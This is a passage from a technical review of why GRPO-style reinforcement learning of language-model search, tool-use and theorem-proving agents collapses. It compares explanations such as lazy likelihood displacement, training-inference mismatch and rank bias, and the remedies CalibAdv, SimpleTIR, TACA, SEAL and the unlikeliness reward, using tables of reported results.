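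The second correction applies to the final answer step, where Wu and colleagues found the worst imbalance. CalibAdv scales up the positive advantages until their total matches the total size of the negative ones. If the negative advantages add up to -6 and the positive ones to 4, it multiplies each positive advantage by 1.5. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, smaller multipliers led to degraded language and eventually collapse, while larger ones kept training stable but limited the model's reward.

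CalibAdv's third correction is to write the tag that opens each stretch of reasoning into the text for the model and leave it out of the update. Correct and wrong trajectories share this tag. When Wu and colleagues counted the tokens whose probabilities changed enough for GRPO to clip them, the tag's two main pieces appeared about 5,500 times each. The next most frequent token appeared 102 times.

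In the first turn, the rewards and penalties on the tag should largely cancel because the whole group shares this opening. Later tags follow different documents, and wrong trajectories can contain more of them. For example, a wrong trajectory that searches three times contains four opening tags, while a correct one that searches once contains two. This may be why a harmless shared token receives a net penalty.

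Wu and colleagues added the corrections one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The last column gives the percentage of outputs with a perplexity above 50, which are almost always nonsense. A perplexity above 50 means the typical token had a probability below one in fifty.

| Version | Average F1 | Nonsensical outputs |
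|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.15 | training collapsed |
| Opening tag supplied | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| Plus smaller penalties on good searches | 56.25 | 6.66% |
| Plus rebalanced answer step | 56.70 | 0.00% |

Supplying one tag was enough for training to complete a full pass over the data, although entropy still rose. Smaller penalties on good searches raised accuracy the most but barely reduced the nonsense, which disappeared only when the rewards and penalties for the answer were equal. Penalising good searches may therefore mainly hurt accuracy, while unequal rewards and penalties for the answer may do more to degrade the model's language.

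### LLDS in a common setting

Wu and colleagues also retrained GRPO and LLDS with the same data and search system as CalibAdv, so the comparison is fairer than one that uses published scores. For each run that collapsed, they used the score from the last checkpoint saved before the collapse.

| Model | GRPO | LLDS | CalibAdv | GRPO collapsed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.15 | 54.70 | 56.70 | step 58 of 205 |
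| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.75 | 49.52 | 51.34 | step 40 of 205 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.64 | no usable checkpoint | 52.26 | step 292 of 410 |

On the first two models, LLDS prevented collapse and gave a relative improvement in F1 of about 11 per cent. This supports Deng and colleagues' main practical claim, though the gain is much smaller than the 37 per cent they report for the 7B base model. The two figures are based on different metrics and training questions, so only part of the gap can be due to the baselines.

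Qwen2.5-3B never began to learn effectively with LLDS. Wu and colleagues think the penalty restricted exploration too much and trapped the model in a poor strategy. This is plausible because LLDS also protects groups in which every response is wrong. Early in training, a weak model fails every attempt at many questions, and LLDS then discourages the model from moving away from those failures. Answer masking also helped Deng and colleagues' 3B base model by loosening the constraint.

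But Deng and colleagues trained 3B models successfully with LLDS. Wu and colleagues used half Deng's learning rate, an F1 reward and different training questions, and they don't report trying a weaker penalty or answer masking. The failure shows that LLDS is sensitive to the training setup, but it doesn't establish that lost exploration was the cause.

### Does falling likelihood cause the collapse?

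The likelihood of correct trajectories starts to fall well before the reward does, which is consistent with the falling likelihood causing the collapse. But for about 60 steps the likelihood falls while the reward is still rising, so a moderate fall does no visible harm. The same penalties could also be lowering the likelihood and destabilising the model independently, without one causing the other.

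Rising entropy adds little independent evidence, because the average log-likelihood of a model's own responses is, by definition, minus the entropy of its distribution over responses. If a model becomes less confident in everything it writes, entropy rises and average log-likelihood falls. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Deng and colleagues describe LLD as stagnant or falling likelihood for both correct and incorrect responses, which would fit a general loss of confidence. The one-step test is better evidence of harm to rewarded trajectories in particular.

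LLDS provides a more direct test because it acts on likelihood and prevents the collapse. But it also keeps the model close to the version that sampled the latest batch, and slower change alone might keep training stable. Not every limit on change is enough, since Deng and colleagues' GRPO runs collapsed despite a small KL penalty toward the starting model, and Wu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not prevent collapse. Applying an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen tokens could help separate the effect of slower change from that of preserving likelihood. Deng and colleagues used such a control when testing NTHR in mathematics, but they report none for LLDS.

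*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) attributes the collapse to a sharp decline in the importance ratio, and its method, SAPO, penalises the divergence between the current and old models token by token. The logarithm of that ratio is −δ, so a falling ratio is the same event as a token losing likelihood since it was sampled. SAPO beat the Search-R1 baseline by 10.6 points, which supports restraining such changes but does not show what starts them. Work on code tools has produced two more explanations. One is a mismatch between the software that samples responses and the software that trains on them, and the other is the unlikely responses that the method SimpleTIR tries to filter out.

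CalibAdv prevents collapse without a likelihood penalty, so protecting likelihood directly is not necessary. CalibAdv may still protect likelihood indirectly, by weakening the penalties that lower it. Wu and colleagues saw token probabilities fall in collapsing runs, but they did not measure whether CalibAdv kept correct trajectories likely. The evidence is consistent with badly placed or excessive penalties lowering likelihood, which then contributes to collapse, but it does not show that falling likelihood is the root cause.

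The breakdown also has two stages, which a single loop does not explain. In Wu and colleagues' runs, entropy first rose as the model produced mixtures of letters and symbols, then fell as it repeated a few tokens endlessly. Token probabilities declined throughout. Wu and colleagues compare the second stage to the squeezing effect.

Training stability also depends on the data. Zhao and colleagues compared four GRPO-based methods in runs of about 700 steps. When they repeated 9,000 questions five times or 15,000 questions three times, at least one method collapsed in the second half of training. A single pass over 45,000 questions gave smoother training for two of the methods, including plain Search-R1. They also needed different learning rates for different methods to avoid collapse. The study did not include LLDS or PPO, but its results mean that a stable run under one method is weak evidence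 about the cause of collapse unless the runs being compared use the same data and learning rate.

### Why PPO is more stable

Deng and colleagues criticise earlier explanations for not explaining why PPO is stable, but their own theorem covers only GRPO, and they do not report the likelihood of correct trajectories under PPO. PPO also uses negative advantages, and the same parameters produce all its responses, so penalising one response can lower the likelihood of another, as in GRPO.

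The effect might be weaker with PPO for two reasons. PPO's critic works token by token, so PPO can in principle assign different advantages to a good search and to the bad answer that followed. PPO also doesn't need several responses to the same question, so a batch is less likely to contain a correct and a wrong trajectory with nearly the same search. Both reasons fit the theory of LLD, but the search experiments don't test them.

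PPO can also collapse. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it was stable with the short prompt and an exact-match reward. With a prompt like Search-R1's, which tells the model to reason before every action, it collapsed as the model wrote more and more reasoning tags. With an F1 reward, it collapsed because the model stopped answering, since giving no answer earned the same zero as a wrong one. Subtracting 0.1 for a missing search and 0.1 for a missing answer fixed this second failure. Both collapses happened without GRPO's group comparison, so a theory of LLD under GRPO would not explain every collapse of a search agent.

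Xu and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability to noise in the group average, because trajectories for one question can differ widely. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each response by its reward without subtracting an average. It was stable on both model sizes, and on Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.437, against 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no average to subtract, a wrong trajectory has a weight of zero, so this amounts to positive-only training. Dropping the group average therefore removes both the noise and the penalties, and REINFORCE's stability is equally consistent with either one causing the collapse.

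## Code execution and other tools over several turns

A code interpreter lets a language model calculate exactly, but it also adds text that the model did not write. Deng and colleagues note that GRPO fails especially badly when such text goes back into the prompt over several turns. Researchers who train models with these tools have proposed several explanations. Some involve penalties on correct steps, as lazy likelihood does, while others do not depend on such penalties.

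### Improbable tokens after tool output

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models to solve mathematics problems with Python. The model reasons and writes a block of code, the software runs the code and appends the output, and the model continues, at first for up to five turns. The reward depends only on the final answer. As in Search-R1, the loss excludes the tool's output.

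When Xue and colleagues allowed a single response with an optional code block, training went smoothly. With several turns, the score collapsed and the gradients spiked repeatedly. They attribute this to the interpreter's output, which can look unlike the text the model was trained on. After reading it, the model spreads its probability more widely and is more likely to sample a low-probability token. That token becomes part of the context for the next turn, so the context moves further from the training text as the turns go on. In one trajectory, the model's own tokens have high probabilities in the first turn, stretches of low probability appear in the second and third, and the fourth is nonsense.

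Improbable tokens also produce larger gradients. For a token c that clipping does not affect, the gradient with respect to the logits has length

(1/N) × ρ × |A| × √(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in the trajectory, ρ is the importance ratio, A is the advantage, and the sum runs over the probabilities P(j) of all tokens in the vocabulary. The square root is the length of the prediction error, the vector that NTHR uses to compare tokens. If the model gives c a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01, the square root is 0.014. With the two probabilities swapped, it is 1.40, about a hundred times larger.

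The importance ratio can make gradients explode, while the square root, which never exceeds 1.42, can only keep them large. For a rewarded token, clipping stops the gradient once the ratio passes its upper limit, but for a penalised token nothing caps a rising ratio. Suppose a penalised token had a probability of one in a million when the model sampled it, and updates on other tokens raise this to one in ten thousand. The ratio is then 100, which makes the token's gradient 100 times larger. Xue and colleagues made four updates on each batch of samples, so the ratio could change between updates.

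Xue and colleagues also describe a credit assignment problem. Improbable tokens are more common in later turns, so a trajectory can start well and fail at the end. GRPO then penalises the sound reasoning and working code of the early turns along with the failure, which they think drives the model back to single-turn answers. This problem is close to lazy likelihood, because successful trajectories may contain the same early turns.

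### Void turns

Xue and colleagues define a void turn as one that contains neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Typical cases are half-finished code, repetitive text and responses that end too early. Void turns are rare in successful trajectories. If a trajectory contains a void turn, SimpleTIR leaves the whole trajectory out of the update, including its good turns. Training is otherwise unchanged.

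Dropping these trajectories changes the balance of rewards and penalties. Suppose two of eight trajectories are correct, three of the six wrong ones contain a void turn, and all eight open with the same sentence. Without the filter, GRPO's pushes on that sentence cancel. If the software does not recompute the advantages after filtering, the sentence receives a net push of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.577 = +1.73. For the trajectories it removes, the filter therefore has the same effect as positive-only training.

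The table compares SimpleTIR with four other versions on the 7B model. Scores are percentages, averaged over 32 answers per question. Because training was unstable without the filter, the last four rows give the best scores within 1,000 gradient steps.

| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleTIR | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
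| Mask the tokens with the highest importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the trajectory | 26.1 | 77.3 |

Masking improbable tokens helped much less than it should have if they were the main cause of the collapse. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds are hard to tune and that masking tokens leaves the early turns penalised. The last row supports the credit explanation. Stopping at a void turn prevents the nonsense that would follow it, but the scores stayed low while the trajectory's penalties remained. However, dropping a trajectory removes both its improbable tokens and its penalties, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Removing the penalty from only the early turns would be a cleaner test.

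SimpleTIR scored 50.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1 for a text-only baseline and 39.6 for ZeroTIR, an earlier method that also trains a model to use tools directly from a base model. The 32B version scored 59.9, compared with 48 for ZeroTIR. ReTool, which begins with supervised training on worked examples, scored 67.0 at that size. The ZeroTIR and ReTool figures come from other groups' reports, so differences in training data and settings may explain some of the gaps.

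### When failed trajectories contain more tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a slower decline in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it was trained to use a code interpreter on DAPO-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. Validation accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model called the interpreter about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. Incorrect trajectories also came to contain more calls than correct ones.

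These runs used a multi-turn version of GRPO that counts a trajectory's reward once for each turn when computing the mean and standard deviation. The advantages then sum to zero over turns, but not necessarily over tool-call tokens. With right-or-wrong rewards, their sum over these tokens is negative exactly when incorrect trajectories contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones.

As an example, take two correct trajectories that each make one call of 50 tokens and then answer, and two incorrect ones that each make three such calls and then answer. Correct trajectories supply 4 of the 12 turns, so the mean reward is 0.33 and the advantages are +1.414 and −0.707. Over turns they balance, since 4 × 1.414 − 8 × 0.707 = 0. Over tool-call tokens they come to

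100 × 1.414 − 300 × 0.707 = −70.7.

Every trajectory here ends with an answer, so each extra tool call raises the share of turns that are calls. Calls make up half of the turns in the correct trajectories and three quarters in the incorrect ones.

The extra calls often come from retries. The model was more likely to call the interpreter again after a failed execution than after a successful one, and on MATH all four models in the study retried more in incorrect trajectories. If the final answer is wrong, GRPO penalises both the failed call and any retry that worked.

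Averaging the update over tokens strengthens the effect, because long failed trajectories then count for more. If each correct trajectory in the example has 500 tokens and each incorrect one has 1,500, tool calls make up a tenth of every trajectory. The average credit for tool calls is then +0.035 per token when all four trajectories count equally, but −0.018 when the average is taken over all 4,000 tokens. In the researchers' run, weighting by length turned tool credit from positive to negative in 73.6 per cent of batches.

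This applies the same arithmetic as for shared sentences and tags to a whole class of tokens. It treats all tool-call tokens as if they affected one another equally, so it fits the tag that opens every call better than the code inside. If penalties on that tag dominated, the model should have called the interpreter less often. The rate of calls barely changed, but their success rate fell. Negative credit may have contributed to the decline, but this pattern is not what the theory most directly predicts.

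### Correcting the credit for tool calls

The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), changes training in three ways:

- If the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, TACA adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero. In the example the average is −0.177, so the advantages on tool calls become +1.59 and −0.53.
- For each prompt, it compares the average reward of trajectories that used a tool with that of trajectories that answered directly. It raises the advantage of the tags that open the more successful kind of response and lowers that of the other kind.
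- It stores tool calls from correct trajectories and trains the model on them again in later updates, with an ordinary supervised loss.

The next table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks after training on MATH, with 32 answers per question.

| Model | GRPO without tools | Multi-turn GRPO | SimpleTIR | TACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28.33 | 28.63 | 27.47 | 33.24 |
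| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.37 | 39.90 | 39.67 | 43.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not reported | 42.59 | not reported | 45.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | not reported | 13.61 | not reported | 15.17 |

Removing any one of the three parts lowered the 1.5B model's score by 2.7 to 3.0 points. The supervised part mattered slightly more than the others. This part directly raises the likelihood of rewarded calls, so it would counteract lazy likelihood whatever the cause. TACA also raised the 1.5B model's success rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, from 56.8 to 67.2 per cent. On the programming benchmark TACO, the average score rose from 41.98 to 53.70. More than half of that gain came from one of four problem sources, where the score rose from exactly 25 to exactly 50, so that source may have supplied only a few problems.

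SimpleTIR did no better than multi-turn GRPO in this comparison, even with matching training settings. The runs started from instruct models, which had already learned to follow a format, and allowed at most six turns, so void turns may have been too rare for the filter to matter. The large gains Xue and colleagues reported probably depend on a setting where unfiltered training breaks down.

### Practising recovery from failed calls

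Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn failures into new training examples. They argue that penalties alone teach a model poorly, partly because of LLD and partly because a penalty discourages the failed call without showing the model what to do next. Small models often respond to an error by repeating an invalid call.

Fission-GRPO begins with an ordinary GRPO update. It then takes the failed attempts, adds an error message to each and has the current model try again several times from that point. A second GRPO update compares these recovery attempts with one another. When every original attempt at a task fails in the same way, GRPO has no differences to learn from, but retrying with the error message can produce both successes and failures.

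When a call has a valid format but the wrong content, the error message comes from a 32B model that Zhang and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples to imitate real runtime errors. This model is given the correct call but should not reveal it, and human reviewers judged 96 per cent of its messages free of leaks. One of the paper's examples of an acceptable message includes the value that the status parameter expects, OPEN, which comes close to revealing the answer.

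Zhang and colleagues tested Fission-GRPO on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.75 to 46.75 per cent, and its rate of recovery after an error rose by 5.7 points. On TAU-Bench, which uses different tools, the gains reached 17.4 per cent. Fission-GRPO adds rewarded examples, but its first update still penalises every token of a failed trajectory, which is the kind of penalty involved in LLD.

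### Control tokens that become too likely

If correct responses lose probability, other text must gain it. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, examined what two small Qwen models wrote as they trained on 300 BFCL tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first started putting pieces of tool-call tags inside ordinary replies. Later, most of its outputs consisted of an opening tool-call tag followed immediately by the end-of-turn marker.

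The model seems to have kept its skill despite this collapse, because it performed relatively well when the evaluation used a different tool format. Lazy likelihood does not predict which tokens will gain probability. The concentration of probability on a few tokens resembles the squeezing effect, but Hao and colleagues did not test for that effect. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training made their runs much more stable but lowered scores on unfamiliar formats and content.

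### Two programs with different probabilities

Developers usually sample responses with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. Both load the same parameters but do the arithmetic differently, and rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly, which is called training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the sampling program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

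In a blog post, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) blamed this mismatch for the failure of four GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base used tools over several turns. Runs that made only one update per batch also failed, so reusing old samples could not be the whole cause. *SimpleTIR*, which had appeared two weeks earlier, gave a different explanation, although Yingru Li and Qian Liu worked on both.

The two explanations may be connected. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the training program's probability for a token, divided by the sampling program's, equals

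1 + (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

where p is the training program's probability and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. In their measurements, ε varied by about the same amount whether the model was confident or not. With ε at 0.5, the ratio is about 1.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 1.52 for one with a probability of 0.2. Tool output that makes a model less confident should therefore make the mismatch worse, although Yu and colleagues worked on mathematics without tools.

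*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the effect with VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. Its tests also cover only mathematics. With an ordinary sampler and the REINFORCE algorithm, the training reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753. Under GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B held a reward of about 0.93 with VeXact, but an ordinary sampler led to near-zero reward when the training program recomputed the old probabilities.

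Lazy likelihood gives no reason to expect matching the two programs to prevent collapse, since the penalties remain. The VeXact runs stayed stable even though they also used negative advantages, so penalties alone were not enough to cause collapse on these problems.

The same paper reports how individual tokens moved during the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K. With an ordinary sampler, 17.3 per cent of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to their advantage, while none did with VeXact. Mismatch cannot cause every such reversal in ordinary mixed groups, because a correct and an incorrect response can open with the same token. That token's probability changes by the same amount in both responses, so any change goes against one of the two advantages. Since no token did so with VeXact, the test must have left out such tokens or used groups without them. Mismatch also cannot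 explain why positive-only training raised likelihood so much more than GRPO in Deng and colleagues' one-step test, because those two updates differed only in the penalties.

Instability may also partly cause mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on the parameters the model has reached in training, and that smaller updates suppress it. A model that is already losing confidence could therefore develop a larger mismatch, which would destabilise it further.

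### Reasoning that ignores the question

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the question. Entropy does not reveal this, because it measures variation among responses to the same prompt. They instead compute how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch, then count how often its own prompt makes it most likely. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignored the question would match its own prompt only 1.6 per cent of the time.

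They trace template collapse to groups in which all trajectories earn nearly the same reward. These groups provide little information about the task, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still apply in full and push the reasoning for every prompt toward the same generic text. The remedy is to rank prompts by the variance of their rewards and keep the top ones until they cover, say, 90 per cent of the total variance. If four prompts have variances of 0.25, 0.20, 0.05 and 0, the filter keeps the first two.

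Under this theory, the harm comes from different groups than the ones that produce lazy likelihood. Lazy likelihood arises when a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, and such groups have high reward variance. *RAGEN-2* predicts that a model will learn best from those groups. Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting prompts into quarters by reward variance and training a separate model on each quarter. Success and dependence on the question both declined steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

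On four tasks, three of them with several turns, filtering raised the average peak success rate of Qwen2.5-3B from 67.6 to 74.5 per cent under PPO and from 67.5 to 71.2 per cent under GRPO. More than half of the PPO gain came from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These results do not rule out lazy likelihood, since the groups most useful for training could also be the ones where penalties most harm the likelihood of correct responses. Template collapse depends on the KL and entropy terms, so it cannot explain failures in runs that use neither.

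### Measuring the likelihood of correct trajectories

Most of these studies observed instability without measuring whether correct trajectories became less likely. Xue and colleagues plotted token probabilities for one trajectory. The VeXact experiment compared token changes with advantages but did not report correct responses separately. The studies of TACA, Fission-GRPO, control tokens and template collapse used indirect measures such as accuracy, tool credit, execution success and the frequency of particular tokens.

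Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, tracked the average log-likelihood of correct trajectories and found that it fell. They trained agents on WebShop and on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Entropy dropped while the models learned the required format, then repeatedly rose sharply and subsided.

Like the theory of LLD, their explanation starts from similar hidden states and overlapping gradients, but it also predicts a recovery. As probability spreads out, the model samples more varied trajectories, the overlap shrinks and correct trajectories regain likelihood. The model then concentrates on them, its trajectories become similar again and the cycle repeats. In Deng and colleagues' "death spiral", by contrast, likelihood keeps falling faster. The cycles appeared across several models and both tasks, but in a run with Llama-3.2-1B on WebShop, entropy surged,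 then reward fell to zero and did not recover.

Like the search-agent curves, these likelihood averages could reflect a general loss of confidence. The gradients provide better evidence. The gradients of penalised trajectories overlapped much more with those of the rest of the group just before one surge in entropy than after it.

Li and colleagues prove that the change in a group's average log-likelihood is the sum of each trajectory's advantage times its average gradient overlap with the group, itself included. This formula is less helpful than it looks, because a drop in the group average is no evidence that the correct trajectories became less likely. In the two-response example used earlier to explain gradient overlap, where the gradients have lengths 1 and 2, the two log-likelihood changes average −1.5 at every angle, even when the gradients do not overlap at all. The average falls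 only because the incorrect response has the longer gradient.

Li and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, adds a small classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states whether a token belongs to a correct or an incorrect trajectory. Training the model to make this prediction easier should reduce the overlap between the two kinds of hidden state. It cannot do so where a correct and an incorrect trajectory begin with the same text, because their hidden states are identical there. The classifier also labels every token of a failed trajectory as incorrect, including its good early steps.

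SEAL nevertheless raised average success in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models, two algorithms and both tasks. On WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO went from 76.95 to 80.08 per cent, and the Llama-3.2-1B run that had ended at zero without SEAL reached 79.69 per cent with it. Li and colleagues also report that the likelihood of correctly formatted trajectories improved. These consistent gains suggest that the extra loss helps, but it could help simply by giving the model more to learn from each trajectory. Training the classifier on shuffled labels would help show whether the gains depend on separating correct from incorrect trajectories.

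## Theorem proving: correct but rare answers

In most of the cases so far, a correct response loses probability because it resembles incorrect ones. A correct response can also fail to gain probability because the model rarely writes it. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found this while training a model to prove theorems. GRPO tended to raise the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the rarest ones.

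### Proofs that a program can check

The proofs were written in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A reward of 1 therefore always means a correct proof, whereas in ordinary mathematics training a faulty derivation can earn the reward by reaching the right number.

He et al. started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which already had some skill at Lean. They trained it with GRPO for one pass over about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and kept 200 others for testing.

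With a perfect checker, a user can sample many proofs and keep any that passes, so pass@k matters more than accuracy on a single attempt. GRPO raised pass@k substantially for k from 1 to 16, but at the largest values of k, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original model.

If each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose training raises p by a fifth. For a theorem with p = 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but pass@512 was already almost 100 per cent. For a theorem with p = 1/512, pass@1 hardly changes, while pass@512 rises from 63 to 70 per cent. Gains at large k must therefore come from theorems that the model seldom proves.

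### Which correct proofs became more likely

To see which proofs GRPO had reinforced, He and colleagues computed the probability of each attempt at the first 800 training theorems under the starting model and the final model. The ratios of the two probabilities contained extreme outliers, so they recorded only whether each correct proof had become more likely. They then ranked the 32 attempts at each theorem by probability under the starting model. The "uplift rate" of a rank is the share of correct proofs at that rank that became more likely.

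The uplift rate was highest for the most probable proofs and lowest for the least probable, which almost never became more likely. He et al. call this rank bias. It meets the definition of LLD with ε = 0, since the least probable proofs earned a reward and most became less likely. Unlike the one-step test, the measurement covers a whole training run, so updates on other theorems may have caused some of the decreases. Rank also depends partly on length, because every extra token lowers a proof's probability.

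*F-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar decline in Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics, measured on a fixed set of correct responses that were rare under the starting model. Their log-likelihood fell most when GRPO sampled 8 responses per prompt, less with 32 and least with 2. The fall may be largest at 8 because a group of 2 is often all correct or all incorrect, which produces no update, while a group of 32 is more likely to contain the rare responses.

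### Competition among three responses

He et al. found rank bias counterintuitive because a given percentage increase in probability adds the same amount to GRPO's objective for every correct proof. They suspected that the optimiser was biased, but a softmax can favour probable answers even when the optimiser follows the exact gradient.

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt, each with its own logit z. Response A is correct and has probability 0.60, B is correct and has probability 0.05, and W is wrong and has probability 0.35. With a reward r of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

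J = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65.

Raising the logit of response j raises its own probability at the rate πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) and lowers that of each other response k at the rate πⱼπₖ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂J/∂zⱼ = πⱼrⱼ − πⱼJ = πⱼ(rⱼ − J),

an identity that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) uses in proving a different kind of collapse. A step along the gradient therefore changes the logits at these rates:

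- A: 0.60 × (1 − 0.65) = +0.2100
- B: 0.05 × (1 − 0.65) = +0.0175
- W: 0.35 × (0 − 0.65) = −0.2275

Both correct responses gain in logit. But a log-probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, and that logarithm changes at the probability-weighted average of the three rates:

0.60 × 0.2100 + 0.05 × 0.0175 − 0.35 × 0.2275 = +0.0473.

Subtracting this average gives the rates at which the log-probabilities change:

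- A: 0.2100 − 0.0473 = +0.163
- B: 0.0175 − 0.0473 = −0.030
- W: −0.2275 − 0.0473 = −0.275

B's probability falls even though B is correct. Its logit rises, but A's rises twelve times as fast because A is twelve times as probable. Lochab and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO, where more likely correct responses get larger expected updates and the gap between them and rarer correct responses widens.

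B loses probability even without bad luck in sampling. A GRPO group of 20 that contains A twelve times, B once and W seven times matches the model's own proportions exactly, so the GRPO update points along the exact gradient. B has an advantage of +0.73 in this group, yet it loses probability. Positive-only training on the same group gives the same update at 35 per cent of the size, so B would still fall, but more slowly.

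B's log-probability falls faster if the wrong answers are more varied. With 35 wrong responses of probability 0.01 each in place of W, its rate of change drops from −0.030 to −0.107. The logits of such improbable responses barely move, so they offset less of A's rise in the average.

The example ignores the parameters that real responses share. If A and B have much text in common, rewarding A can also make B more likely. Exact repeats are also rare among long responses, so the arithmetic applies best to short answers, or to whole approaches to a problem. He and colleagues used a small test environment close to the example, in which a two-layer network picked one of 128 actions. GRPO again favoured correct actions that were already probable.

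### The unlikeliness reward

The remedy in *Rewarding the Unlikely* is to pay less for a common proof than for a rare one. In a group of G attempts, let rank 1 be the most probable under the current model and rank G the least probable. The reward becomes

rᵢ = Rᵢ × (1 − β × (G − rankᵢ) / G)

where Rᵢ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.25. Wrong proofs still earn nothing.

In a group of eight proofs where only the most likely (rank 1) and the least likely (rank 8) are correct, those two get rewards of 0.78 and 1. Ordinary GRPO would give both an advantage of +1.73. With the new rewards, the most likely proof gets +1.43 and the least likely gets +2.00.

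GRPO can penalise correct proofs for being common, although He and colleagues say that correctness still decides the direction of each sample's update because they skip groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed. If 31 of 32 attempts are correct and the wrong one is the least probable, the 12 most probable correct proofs score below the group's mean, so GRPO gives them negative advantages. Something like this may have happened in training, where the number of distinct proofs dropped at first and later recovered. He and colleagues suggest that penalties on the dominant proofs let rarer ones return.

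Making two or three updates on each batch also helped. The early updates push the likely proofs past the clipping limit, where they stop contributing, so the remaining updates act on the other proofs. Each extra update added about 70 seconds to a step of roughly 190 seconds, and training became unstable with four updates per batch.

Other researchers define rarity by content instead of probability. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) sorts each group of responses by strategy and gives larger advantages to correct ones whose strategy is uncommon in the group. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) finds that the total positive weight GRPO gives to a cluster of correct solutions is proportional to the cluster's size. Its method, Cue-GRPO, multiplies the weight of solutions that appear once by 1.43 and the weight of the largest clusters by 0.46. With 256 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems, it produced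 more correct answers than GRPO on 29 problems and fewer on 15, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

### Results at different numbers of samples

The next table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved at least once in 32 attempts. Training made only one pass through the data, so every theorem was new to the model when it attempted the proof.

| Version | Theorems proved |
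|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three updates per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

All versions listed below plain GRPO in the table also used a KL penalty five times as strong. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone kept pass@k from falling but did not raise it substantially above the starting model's, and the rarest proofs still did not gain probability. On the 200 test theorems, the unlikeliness reward raised pass@k considerably at large k and lowered it slightly at k = 1 and 2. With two updates per batch, it also reversed the rank bias: rare correct proofs gained probability more often than common ones did.

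He and colleagues then trained on 11,000 harder theorems and compared the resulting model with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek had trained with GRPO from the same starting model on data it did not release. The table gives the percentage of theorems each model proved. MiniF2F is a standard benchmark of competition problems.

| Model | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 128 attempts | Test theorems, 32 attempts | Test theorems, 128 attempts |
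|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.1 | 49.2 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO model | 49.2 | 51.2 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 48.8 | 50.6 | 84.3 | 88.8 |

The new model leads only on the test theorems at 128 attempts, where the margin is 1.3 points and the standard deviations are 0.7 and 0.9. The controlled comparison on the smaller dataset is better evidence for the method.

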